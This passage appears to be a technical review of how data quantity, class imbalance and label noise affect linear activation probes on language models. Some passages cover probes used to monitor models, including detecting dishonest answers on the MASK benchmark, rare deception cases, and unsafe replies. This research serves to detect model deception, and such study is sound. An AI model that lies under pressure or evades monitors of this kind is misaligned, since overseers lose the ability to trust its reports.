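Adding labelled sentences of one kind makes a probe's score on that kind higher and more precise, but may not improve its score on other kinds. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 49 datasets of correct and incorrect text, including quiz answers and summaries. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54% on eight other datasets.

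Training on 41 other datasets raised the average on the same eight to 69%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The method needs a little more labelled data than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues also used 100 labelled validation examples per dataset to choose which of the model's internal vectors to probe.

Training examples from the dataset being tested still helped a great deal. On XSum, a set of news summaries, accuracy was 64% with training data from other tasks and 66% after adding another set of news summaries. It rose to 90% when the training data included examples from XSum itself.

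#### Learning curves for three kinds of monitoring

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) offered an explanation for why some probes need more data than others. Its probes monitor conversations for one of three properties: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Like the sAwMIL truth probe, they use the activations at all positions instead of only the last. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and tested them on 14 sets containing 6,462 conversations.

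The next table shows the average AUC on Gemma 3 27B when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the training data from a prompt that described the kinds of test conversation. A curve saturates at the size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to the AUC. The last column gives the range across all four writing models.

| Property | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
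| High-stakes situation | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
| Harmful reply | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 110–350 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 350 to over 590 |

To compare curves that end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the final level and k is the steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain. The median of this half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions.

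The obvious explanation is that instruction-following is a harder property. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes for each test set on only examples of the same kind, on a mixture of all kinds, and on that mixture with the test set's kind left out. The results below are for real conversations, not generated ones.

| Property | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Share of gain without own kind | AUC on other kinds |
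|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Follows the instruction | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

All three properties need similar amounts of data when the training examples match the kind of failure the probe has to detect. The properties differ in how much examples of one kind of failure help with detecting another. Training a probe on unjustified refusals does little to help it detect replies that contradict a document, so most of a mixed training set is of little use for any one kind of failure. This weak transfer accounts for about two thirds of the gap between instruction-following and the other properties on real conversations, and about four fifths on generated ones.

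More data of the wrong kind can reduce performance. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote instruction examples without a description of the test conversations, the AUC rose to 0.78 at 80 examples, then fell to 0.71 at 590.

Checkervarty turns the explanation into a rule for planning. Let K be the number of kinds and T the average AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A mixture then needs about

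R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. With five kinds, R is 1.8 if T is 0.9 and 4.2 if T is 0.6. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets on real conversations, and for 8 of 13 on generated ones.

The comparison between properties covers only three, and many of the estimates are imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The same measurement can be used with short sentences and last-token probes, though the exact numbers will probably differ.

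Researchers could already use Valer and colleagues' data to train a subjectivity probe on the German sentences and test it on the Italian ones, or to train a truth probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about Spanish words. Truth will probably behave more like instruction-following than like high-stakes situations, since probes trained on plain statements about cities often fail on negated ones. If so, a few dozen examples of each kind of statement may help more than thousands of extra statements about cities.

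## Class balance: what a score means when labels are uneven

Even with plenty of sentences, a score is hard to interpret if most of them have the same label. Valer and colleagues describe all four of their datasets as well balanced. This is true of language, tense and truth, but their baseline for subjectivity implies that about 64% of the sentences in that dataset are objective. The competition data they drew on has a similar split. *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini, 2025) gives label counts for five languages, and 63% of the sentences are objective overall.

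### What a constant answer scores

A classifier that always answers "objective" has an accuracy of 0.64 on a set of 64 objective and 36 subjective news sentences. For "objective", its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.64, so F1 is 2 × 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.78. It never labels a sentence "subjective", so its F1 for that class is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.39. Its AUC is 0.50 because it gives every sentence the same score.

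The table compares this with other ways of answering without reading the sentence. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the two labels.

| Answer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "objective" | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always "subjective" | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
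| "Subjective" at random, 36% of the time | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

An accuracy of 0.60 is therefore worse than a constant answer, while a macro-F1 of 0.60 is clearly better than any of these guesses. The constant answer is a weak baseline for macro-F1, because a coin toss scores higher.

Accuracy becomes nearly useless when one label is very rare. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model is about to step into a conversation, and always predicting silence gives high accuracy. The paper therefore uses AUC as its main measure and balanced accuracy as a secondary one.

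AUC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how common each label is in the test data. Suppose a probe finds 80% of the subjective sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the objective ones. If 36% of the sentences are subjective, 82% of the flagged sentences are subjective. If only 1% are subjective, this falls to 7%, although the AUC is the same. For this reason, *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which probes for errors in a model's reasoning steps, also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores roughly the share of positive examples on that measure, so the baseline is about 0.36 on one of the paper's test sets and 0.22 on the other.

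### The baselines in Valer and colleagues' study

Valer and colleagues compare the F1 of each model's answers with a majority-class baseline. The next table lists their baselines beside the scores a constant answer would get on their data.

| Label | Largest class | Reported baseline | Constant answer, accuracy | Constant answer, macro-F1 | Llama, F1 | Gemma, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | below 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
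| Tense | 36.9% | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Subjectivity | about 64% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Truth | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Three of the baselines match the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but the 0.64 for tense is too high, because no tense makes up more than 37% of the sentences in either the sample or the full *EnglishTense* dataset. It may be the subjectivity figure copied into the neighbouring column. The mistake is harmless, since both models score far above 0.64 on tense.

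For subjectivity, the conclusion depends on how the models' F1 scores were averaged. Valer and colleagues do not say which average they used, but their results for Gemma make it fairly clear. Gemma's collapse score shows that its probabilities hardly vary between sentences. If both Gemma and its probe nearly always answer "fact", the probe's scores would be as follows.

| F1 average | Against the correct labels | Against Gemma's answers |
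|---|---|---|
| Macro | 0.39 | about 0.50 |
| Weighted | 0.50 | about 1 |
| Micro | 0.64 | about 1 |
| Reported | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Only macro-F1 fits, and it fits both figures.

If so, the claim that both models do worse than the majority class on subjectivity is wrong. The matching baseline is 0.39. Llama's 0.63 is well above it, and above the 0.50 from random guessing in the right proportions. Gemma's 0.41 is about the same as the score for a constant answer.

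Comparing accuracies would not rescue the claim. With two labels, macro-F1 can never be higher than accuracy. Let E be the share of errors, a the share of correctly labelled objective sentences and c the share of correctly labelled subjective ones. Then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + E) + 2c / (2c + E)]

Since a + c = 1 − E, the average is largest when a and c are equal, where it equals the accuracy, 1 − E. Llama's accuracy is therefore at least about 0.63 and could well be above 0.64. Gemma's should be close to 0.64 if it nearly always answers "fact". Llama's answers on subjectivity are still mediocre, but they contain information about the annotators' labels.

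### What uneven training data do to a probe

A probe trained on uneven data learns that one label is more common, and it stores this in its constant term. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, start from a standard identity that shows why. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of subjective and objective sentences, and let f₁(h) and f₀(h) be how common an activation h is among each kind. Then

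log [p(subjective | h) / p(objective | h)] = log(π₁ / π₀) + log [f₁(h) / f₀(h)]

The class shares appear only in log(π₁ / π₀), which is the same for every sentence. If the other term is linear in the activation, say w · h + c, the ideal probe has weights w and the constant

b = c + log(π₁ / π₀)

With balanced training data the added term is 0. With 36% subjective sentences it is −0.58, and with 1% it is −4.60. A sentence that gets a probability of 0.80 from a probe trained on balanced data would get 0.69 from one trained on the 36% data and 0.04 from one trained on the 1% data. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the last probe would label almost nothing subjective. But all three probes rank the sentences in the same order, so they have the same AUC.

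This is exact only if the log-odds are linear and the probe has enough data to find the right weights. Glasserman and Li study the case where the number of common examples grows without limit and the number of rare ones stays fixed. They extend Owen's result that, in logistic regression, the constant goes to minus infinity but the weights converge to finite values. For logistic regression, these values depend on the rare examples only through their mean. A probe for rare subjective sentences could then do badly if those sentences are of different kinds, such as sarcasm and calls to action, because their average may resemble neither.

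The proof assumes that the two groups overlap in every direction. They usually do not when a probe has thousands of weights and only a few thousand sentences to fit, so its weights also depend on regularisation.

Rare examples also carry more information than common ones. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain this with the formula for the variance of the fitted weights. Each example reduces the variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of being rare. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.01. Rare examples usually get higher predicted probabilities if the classifier works at all, so adding one reduces the variance more than adding a common example.

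In King and Zeng's own example, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries recorded a war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, then correcting the regression's constant term. They also show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations.

### Reweighting, resampling and moving the threshold

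Researchers have several ways to stop a probe from favouring the common label. They can give sentences with the rare label more weight in the training loss. They can resample the data by dropping common examples or repeating rare ones. Or they can train the probe on the original data and then change the cut-off for assigning a label.

For a linear probe with plenty of data, these methods give nearly the same answers. When 36% of the sentences are subjective, weighting the two labels equally raises the probe's constant term by 0.58. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.36 changes exactly the same answers. Repeating sentences with the rarer label is a form of weighting. Dropping sentences with the more common label also balances the data, but it would discard about 1,800 of 6,472 sentences in a training set the size of Valer and colleagues' for subjectivity.

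The exact weight can matter little. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* gives a weight of 3 to reasoning steps with errors, which make up 26% of the steps in its training data, and results were robust for any weight between 2 and 5. The formula implies this for AUC, because changing the weight should mostly move the constant.

Balancing the training data means that the probe's probabilities no longer match the data it will be used on. A guide by SAS, a statistics software company, corrects this by weighting the training examples. If p₁ is the share of positives in the real population and r₁ is their share in the training data, each positive example gets the weight p₁/r₁ and each negative one gets (1 − p₁)/(1 − r₁). For a balanced training set and news in which 36% of sentences are subjective, the weights are 0.72 and 1.28. Adding −0.58 to the constant after training, instead of weighting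 the examples, has the same effect.

#### A threshold experiment on subjectivity

Fasulo and colleagues tried moving the threshold on the competition's subjectivity data. They fine-tuned a multilingual language model, mDeBERTa-V3, instead of training a probe, but thresholds work the same way for both. They trained with class weights, then tried every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 on a development set and kept the one with the best macro-F1. The table shows the results on separate test sentences.

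| Language | Subjective, test | Macro-F1, cut-off 0.5 | Macro-F1, tuned | Subjective F1, cut-off 0.5 | Subjective F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.418 | 0.560 |
| Bulgarian | 43% | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.697 | 0.722 |
| English | 25% | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| German | 33% | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Italian | 27% | 0.705 | 0.765 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

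Fasulo and colleagues attribute the gains for Arabic and Italian to strong class imbalance, but Arabic's labels are among the most even of the five languages, so imbalance cannot explain its gains. Calculating how many sentences the model labelled each way, using the F1 scores and label counts, suggests a different explanation.

In Arabic, 323 of the 748 test sentences are subjective. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model labelled 198 sentences subjective, 109 of them correctly. After tuning, it labelled 388 subjective, 199 of them correctly. Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.5% to 58.2%. The F1 for "subjective" rose from 0.42 to 0.56, which is still below the 0.60 that labelling every sentence subjective would have given.

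In Italian the threshold moved the other way. The model at first labelled 236 sentences subjective when only 136 were, probably because the class weights, meant to correct for imbalance, had pushed it too far. After tuning, it labelled only about 80 subjective. So tuning the threshold corrected for whatever bias the trained model had. Sahitaj and colleagues also combined class weights with a lower cut-off for "subjective", 0.45, and may have corrected for the same imbalance twice.

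### A handful of positive examples

Sometimes a researcher has only a few examples of the rarer label. In AI monitoring, for instance, honest behaviour is plentiful but confirmed cases of deception may be very few. With this problem in mind, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* whether it is better to match a few positive examples with equally few negative ones or to use all the negatives available.

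One task was to detect spam emails, using activations from Gemma 2 9B and up to 1,750 negative examples. The other was to detect dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict answers it gave to neutral questions, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B and up to 340 negative examples. The Llama model is instruction-tuned, but the Gemma model appears to be the base version.

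The data include only examples where the model seemed to know the right answer, and the test sets have balanced labels. The metrics are AUC and recall at a cut-off where the probe wrongly flags 1% of the negatives. The table gives the average change across the five best probes when all the negatives are used instead of a balanced set. For text messages, the probes were the ones trained on emails.

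| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives clearly help when there are ten positives or fewer, and make little difference to AUC beyond 50 positives. With five positives, the balanced email probe learns from ten examples and the imbalanced one from 1,755, so the comparison is mainly between less data and more, and does not show that imbalance itself helps. The linear probes also used class weights, so the many negatives did not simply outweigh the few positives.

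The results on text messages were worse, and recall fell in both ranges. The extra emails may teach a probe what ordinary business email looks like, which helps little in recognising an ordinary text message.

#### Synthetic positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam, based on between one and ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 probe designs. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real examples. The probes had probably begun to learn the style of the generated text, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

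Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class declined most, perhaps because many similar examples shift the average towards them. Probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, kept improving even at twenty times.

#### Where the negatives come from

Negative examples that are easy to collect often come from a different source than the positives, which creates a confound. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the population, because the patients also differ in their inclination to see a doctor. *Why2Speak* had the same problem, since its positive examples came from reconstructed scenarios and many of its negatives from ordinary dialogue. When the probes had to separate positives from negatives within one type of scenario,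 their performance before the model had reasoned about the case fell almost to that of a classifier that used only the text. Their performance after the reasoning stayed close to perfect.

A score is also hard to measure when there are very few positives. *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that a bootstrap resample can then contain only one label, which leaves the AUC undefined and the score without a confidence interval.

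### When balancing does not help

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested class weights on much more uneven data. Their probes predicted whether a safety classifier would call a model's reply unsafe, which it did for only 2% to 12% of replies. All six models were instruction-tuned. The probes' input was the angles between a model's activations and those for 600 reference prompts, rather than the activations themselves, so that a probe trained on one model could also work on another. The table shows how class weights changed the AUC of the linear probes.

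| Source of the prompts | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +0.004 | −0.021 |
| Toxic-chat | −0.002 | −0.009 |

Balancing the classes hardly changed the AUC within one model, as the formula for the constant predicts. But it helped attention probes substantially. These probes also have to learn which tokens to read, and a few unsafe replies give them little to learn from. Balancing did not help small neural networks when Bakker and Louizos applied them to other models.

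### What to report

To judge a score on uneven labels, readers need to know each label's share of the training and test data, and the score on the same measure for always giving the same answer. For subjectivity, Valer and colleagues could have said in one line that 64% of the sentences are objective and that always answering "fact" gives a macro-F1 of 0.39. Reporting F1 for each label would also help, because a model can get a macro-F1 of 0.41 either by doing poorly on both labels or by almost never using one of them.

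## Label noise: wrong, disputed and redefined labels

The scores so far treat the dataset's labels as correct. But some labels are wrong, some are open to dispute, and some concern facts the model never learned. The table has one sentence from each of the four tasks. The errors in the first two rows are invented.

| Problem | Sentence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Een man zingt en speelt gitaar. | An annotator clicks on "Polish" instead of "Dutch". |
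| Systematic error | She changed her will. | A program labels every sentence containing "will" as future. |
| Disagreement | What could possibly go wrong? | Annotators differ on whether the question is ironic. |
| Correct but unknown to the model | The city of Bissau is in Congo. | The label is "false", but the model may know nothing about Bissau. |

Random errors usually make a probe look worse than it is. Systematic errors can make it look better.

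### What random flips do to a score

Suppose a probe is right about a share a of the test sentences, and a share e of the test labels are wrong at random. With two labels, the probe agrees with the dataset when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A probe that is right 95% of the time therefore scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 when 10% of the labels are wrong. The table shows how the score falls as the share of wrong labels rises.

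| Wrong labels | Score of a 95% accurate probe | Score of a 90% accurate probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |

The better probe still scores higher, but the difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it takes more test sentences to detect. A researcher who knows the label error rate e, for instance from rechecking a sample by hand, can calculate the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

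If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, even a perfect probe scores only 1 − e. A score clearly above that on new sentences means the errors are not random and the probe has learned some of them. This may have happened with the tense task of Conneau and colleagues. In their check of 200 sentences, 85% of the labels were correct, yet the BERT probe cited by Alajrami and Aletras scored 90%. The check has a margin of error of about five points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

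*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a more general formula that covers tense and language, which have more than two labels. If every wrong label is equally likely, the second term becomes (1 − a)e/(c − 1), where c is the number of labels. The score in the example is still 0.86 with three tenses or twenty languages.

The formula needs a further correction when some sentences are harder for both the annotators and the probe. Suppose half the sentences are easy, with no wrong labels and no probe errors. In the other half, 20% of the labels are wrong and the probe is right 90% of the time. The averages are the same as before, but the measured accuracy is 0.87 because the probe's errors coincide with wrong labels a little more often.

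### Why random flips leave the best probe unchanged

Wrong labels in the training data do less damage than one might expect. Let p be the probability that a statement with a certain activation is true. If a share e of the labels flip at random, the probability that the dataset labels it true is

(1 − 2e)p + e

as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, explain. With 10% flips, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.58. Any value above 0.5 stays above 0.5 as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, so the best possible classifier gives the same answers as before.

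The limit is higher with more labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts it at (K − 1)/K for K labels, which is 67% for three tenses and 95% for twenty languages. If 90% of the Dutch sentences had a random wrong label, 10% would still be labelled Dutch, compared with about 5% for each of the other nineteen languages.

Flips that affect one label more than the other change the answers. Suppose annotators miss 20% of subjective sentences but never call an objective sentence subjective. Under a formula in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016), a sentence with probability p of being subjective then has probability 0.8p of being labelled subjective. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.48, which is below the 0.5 cut-off, so the sentence is wrongly classed as objective. The sentences keep the same order of probability, so lowering the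 cut-off to 0.4 solves the problem.

#### The cost in training data

With noisy labels, a probe needs more examples to find the same boundary. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves a lower limit. Take two candidate classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of sentences, one of which is correct. No method can guarantee picking the correct one more than 75% of the time if the number of training examples is at most

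n = 1 / (2Δ(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e))

If the classifiers disagree on 1% of sentences, this is 28 examples at 10% noise, 147 at 30% and 616 at 40%. These numbers are too small as a target for a real dataset, but they show how fast the number of examples rises as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%.

#### Linear probes

The guarantee about the best classifier covers classifiers that can draw any boundary, but a linear probe can draw only flat ones. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a dataset from Long and Servedio (2010) that a flat boundary separates perfectly. With any amount of random label flipping, logistic regression does no better than guessing, however many examples it has. Long and Servedio designed the data to produce this failure, so an ordinary tense probe won't necessarily fail in the same way.

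The difference of means avoids the problem. If true and false statements are equally common and a share e of the labels flip, the two averages become

(1 − e)μ₊ + eμ₋ and (1 − e)μ₋ + eμ₊

and their difference is (1 − 2e)(μ₊ − μ₋). The vector is shorter but points in the same direction. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that a mean classifier of this kind therefore makes the same predictions with or without the noise. That is true of the exact averages, and with a finite sample the estimated direction becomes less precise.

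Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that strong L2 regularisation makes logistic regression and most similar methods robust in the same way. Without regularisation, probes on large activations can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

### Systematic errors

A random split puts the same systematic errors in the training and test sets. Suppose a program labels tense by a keyword rule that is wrong for 10% of sentences. A probe that reproduces the rule scores 100%, while one that always identifies tense correctly scores 90%. Selecting the probe with the higher score would therefore be a mistake, and adding more sentences labelled by the same program would make that choice look more certain.

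Errors like this still occur in new research. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels mark some correct answers as incorrect, and the probes were trained on those labels. The paper discloses this but still reports scores based on the uncorrected labels. If the mislabelled answers share a feature, such as an unusual way of writing a number, a probe can learn to treat that feature as a sign of failure.

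#### An audit of grammar labels

Probes can also help to find wrong labels, because a sentence is worth checking by hand if a probe's confident prediction contradicts its label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an example in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B was active mainly on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical did seem to be ungrammatical.

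They first noticed the errors through the autoencoder, but later found that ordinary logistic regression on the activations could identify them too.

To estimate how common the errors were, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check by the creators of CoLA, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. The 25% figure is not a reliable count of wrong labels because it may include many mistakes by the models, which could easily make the same ones.

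Kantamneni and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the original labels: one on the single feature, one on 128 features, and a logistic regression on the activations. Scored against the models' verdicts on new sentences, all three were about as accurate as the original labels. Where the verdict and the label differed, the single-feature classifier did best and logistic regression did clearly worst.

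A likely reason is that a classifier with one feature can barely learn the labels' mistakes, while logistic regression has thousands of weights with which to fit them. But the single feature must do worse on the other sentences, since its overall accuracy is no higher. If it is right on about half of the 25% of sentences with disputed labels and on 75% overall, it is right on about 83% of the rest, where the original labels are right by definition. The single feature is useful for finding suspicious sentences but would be a poor replacement for the labels.

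The same search turned up a different problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. Here, too, the researchers also found the problem with logistic regression, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they applied it to other text. The labels were not in question, and correcting labels would not remove this kind of confound.

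### Disagreement and changing definitions

When annotators disagree about whether a sentence is subjective, it may not be possible to say who is wrong. Antici and colleagues used rules to settle such cases. They discouraged annotators from relying on their own idea of subjectivity and treated every disagreement as a reason to discuss the sentence or make the guidelines more precise.

This makes the labels more consistent but ties them to one definition. In an influential 1999 scheme, Wiebe and colleagues counted sentences about the writer's own feelings as subjective, while Antici and colleagues count them as objective. The sentence about being surprised at one's emotions during a service would therefore have opposite labels in the two schemes, even if no annotator made a mistake. Antici and colleagues had this problem with an earlier Italian corpus, so they relabelled its quotations and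 emotional sentences by hand before combining it with the English one.

The alternative is to keep the disagreement as a soft label. If two of three annotators call a sentence subjective, the probe's target is 2/3 instead of 1. The penalty for a predicted probability q is then

−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 2/3. The probe learns to be unsure about such sentences, and a single disputed label has less influence on its weights. The loss is the same as for a probe trained on a model's probabilities, apart from a constant.

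Soft labels work best with many annotators. With two, the only possible targets are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a careless click looks the same as a real difference of opinion. Researchers must also decide whether to use votes cast before or after discussion, since discussion removes most of the disagreement.

Disputed sentences also affect the test score. In the English corpus, 20 of the 219 test sentences needed a third annotator, including 16 of the 113 subjective ones. A probe that disagreed with the third annotator on all 20 would lose nine points of accuracy, even if it agreed with one of the first two annotators each time. Antici and colleagues flagged these sentences, so researchers can score them separately.

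### Keeping only what the model gets right

A truth label can be correct and still unsuitable for a probe, as with the statement about Bissau. A common remedy is to have the model label the sentences first and keep only those it labels correctly.

Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for both of their tasks. For spam, they showed the model a few labelled examples, asked whether a new email was spam and compared the raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They kept a spam email only if "Yes" scored higher and an ordinary email only if "No" did. For dishonesty, they kept a question only if the model answered it correctly when nothing pressured it to lie. Without this step, a wrong answer might come from ignorance instead of dishonesty.

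Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that the filter is permissive, because it also keeps emails on which the model is very unsure. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to probabilities of only 52.5% and 47.5%. They suggest requiring a larger difference, or using a separate probe to judge what the model believes.

Lucky guesses that pass the filter are another problem. If a model classifies 80 of 100 true-or-false statements reliably and the other 20 at random, it will get about 90 right, and about 11 per cent of those will be lucky guesses.

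The filter also changes the dataset in ways that can bias a comparison:

- It removes difficult sentences, so the probe's score rises and no longer applies to the full dataset.
- It keeps a wrong label if the model makes the same mistake as the annotators, for example about a popular misconception.
- It can upset the class balance. If Gemma calls nearly every sentence a fact, as its results on subjectivity suggest, the filter removes nearly all the subjective sentences.

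Most importantly, the correct label and the model's answer are identical for every sentence in a filtered dataset, so it is impossible to tell from that dataset which of the two a probe has learned to predict.

### Relabelling statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid guessing what a model knows by adding statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned whether this is true, so they label it "neither". In a probe with only two labels, such statements have to be given one or the other, and the choice can move the probe's decision boundary.

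*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this choice matters in 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements cover city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

Most of the "neither" statements use invented names. The rest, between 21% and 29% depending on the subject, come from fiction. One example is that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. A model may well have read this, although the city does not exist.

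The experiment works as follows:

1. Train a probe to separate true statements from everything else.
2. Move one group of "neither" statements, either invented or fictional, to the "true" side and train the probe again.
3. Test both probes on the same held-out true statements.
4. Count how many of the statements that the first probe called true the second one no longer does.

The table shows the share of all examples whose labels changed, calculated from the published counts, and the upper limit on the median share of true statements lost. The invented names in the table imitate the spelling of real ones.

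| Subject | Relabelled, invented names | Relabelled, fiction | True statements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 18% | 7% | under 2% |
| Medical treatments | 10% | 8% | under 4% |
| Word definitions | 24% | 17% | under 8% |

The boundary moved surprisingly little around the true statements. Invented names often caused at least as much loss as fiction, particularly for medicine and word definitions, and Dies and colleagues attribute this to the names being unfamiliar. But the groups also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity. For cities, the invented group is two and a half times as large as the fictional one.

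Adding statements to the "true" side should mainly make a probe call more statements true, and the most obvious risk is that some of them will be false. Dies and colleagues tested only true statements, so their results do not show how many false ones the probe began to call true.

The statements that the probes or the models' own answers lost often had debatable labels. Some contained ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. Others involved rare words or loose categories, such as "a string" for a violin. Retraining a probe with slightly different labels could therefore be another way to find sentences that need checking.

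### Does the model's answer avoid the problem?

Valer and colleagues use the model's answer as the target, which removes the annotators' errors from the training data. This leaves no label noise when the aim is to predict the model's answers, but it replaces the annotators' mistakes with the model's when the aim is to find out whether the model represents truth or tense.

The noise formula implies that if Llama's mistakes were random flips, no probe could match its answers on new sentences much more often than the correct labels do. On truth, tense and subjectivity, the probe matched them clearly more often, so Llama's mistakes on these tasks are mostly systematic, or at least predictable from the activations.

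A few of the mistakes may be random. On the language task, Llama's F1 against the correct labels was 0.97, and a support vector machine probe trained on its answers reached 0.99, as one would expect if the probe averaged out some random mistakes.

The model's answers can also be less stable than a probe. In a second version of their experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 of the "neither" statements in the prompt before asking about a true one. With invented names in the prompt, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. With fiction, it stopped accepting 27%. For word definitions, the losses were 49% to 67% with invented names and 34% with fiction. These losses are far larger than those from retraining the probe, though the two changes are not equivalent, and an answer of "neither" also counted as a loss.

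A forced choice can also hide ignorance. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.02 and "False" 0.01, and spreads the rest over other words. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33, which looks like a mild belief that the statement is true. Offering "neither" as a third answer, or recording the permitted answers' total probability before rescaling, would distinguish ignorance from mild belief.

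Correct labels therefore remain useful even when the probe does not train on them. Valer and colleagues used them to check for bias in the model's answers, and found that with the prompt for the Jacobian method, Llama's answers on subjectivity were heavily biased towards "False". Comparing the labels with the model's answers also helps to find errors. Llama's truth answers differ from the labels on roughly 14% of 9,123 statements, or about 1,300. Checking a random 200 of these by hand would show, to within about seven percentage points, how often the label is wrong and how often the model is.

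## Using the tasks to compare interpretability methods

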